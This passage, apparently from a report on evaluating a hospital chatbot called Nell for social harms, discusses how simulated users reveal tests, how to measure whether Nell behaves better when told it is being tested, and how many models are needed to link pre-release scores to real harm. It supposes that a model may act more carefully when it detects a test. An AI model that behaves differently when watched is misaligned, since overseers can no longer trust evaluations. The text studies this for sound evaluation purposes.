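Realism matters much more for claims about what a model tends to do. A simulated Daniel who spells everything correctly, describes his symptoms in order and gets worse on schedule gives many clues that the chat is a test. If Nell detects the test, it may reply as carefully as it can, and the hospital would learn only how Nell behaves when it detects a test. The most realistic test would replay a real chat and have Nell write one reply, but testing for a harm that takes an hour to develop requires a simulated user, whose messages would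 contain the same kinds of clues.

The hospital can measure how much this matters for Nell by running the same chats with and without a line in the system prompt stating that the conversation is a test. If Nell confirms fewer delusions with the line, its ordinary test scores are probably too favourable. If the rates are equal, Nell may behave the same whether or not it detects a test, or it may have detected the test in both versions. Replaying real chats with and without the line would help to distinguish between these explanations.

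### Social scores and harm after release

None of the studies of theory of mind or personas cited so far compares a model's scores with harm measured after its release, although such a study may exist. The closest persona result, the correlation between distance from the Assistant Axis and harmful replies, came from a laboratory. Williams and colleagues report real-world rates for emotional reliance and for reinforcing delusions, but no theory-of-mind or persona scores for the same models.

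Testing whether evaluations before release predict harmful behaviour afterwards would take more models than any one company releases in a year. With the four models in OpenAI's study, even a correlation of 0.9 could easily be due to chance. For an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation, researchers would need about 29 models if the correlation is 0.5 and about 85 if it is 0.3. They would also have to control for the models' general ability and compare models with similar users. Otherwise, a companion app would look more harmful than a coding assistant simply because lonelier people write to it.

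Even then, the outcome would be the number of harmful replies, not the number of people harmed. Researchers would need surveys, complaints and follow-up studies to learn whether the users whose dependence GPT-5.4 encouraged saw less of their families. The hospital could find this out more easily than most companies because it can ask Daniel's sisters.
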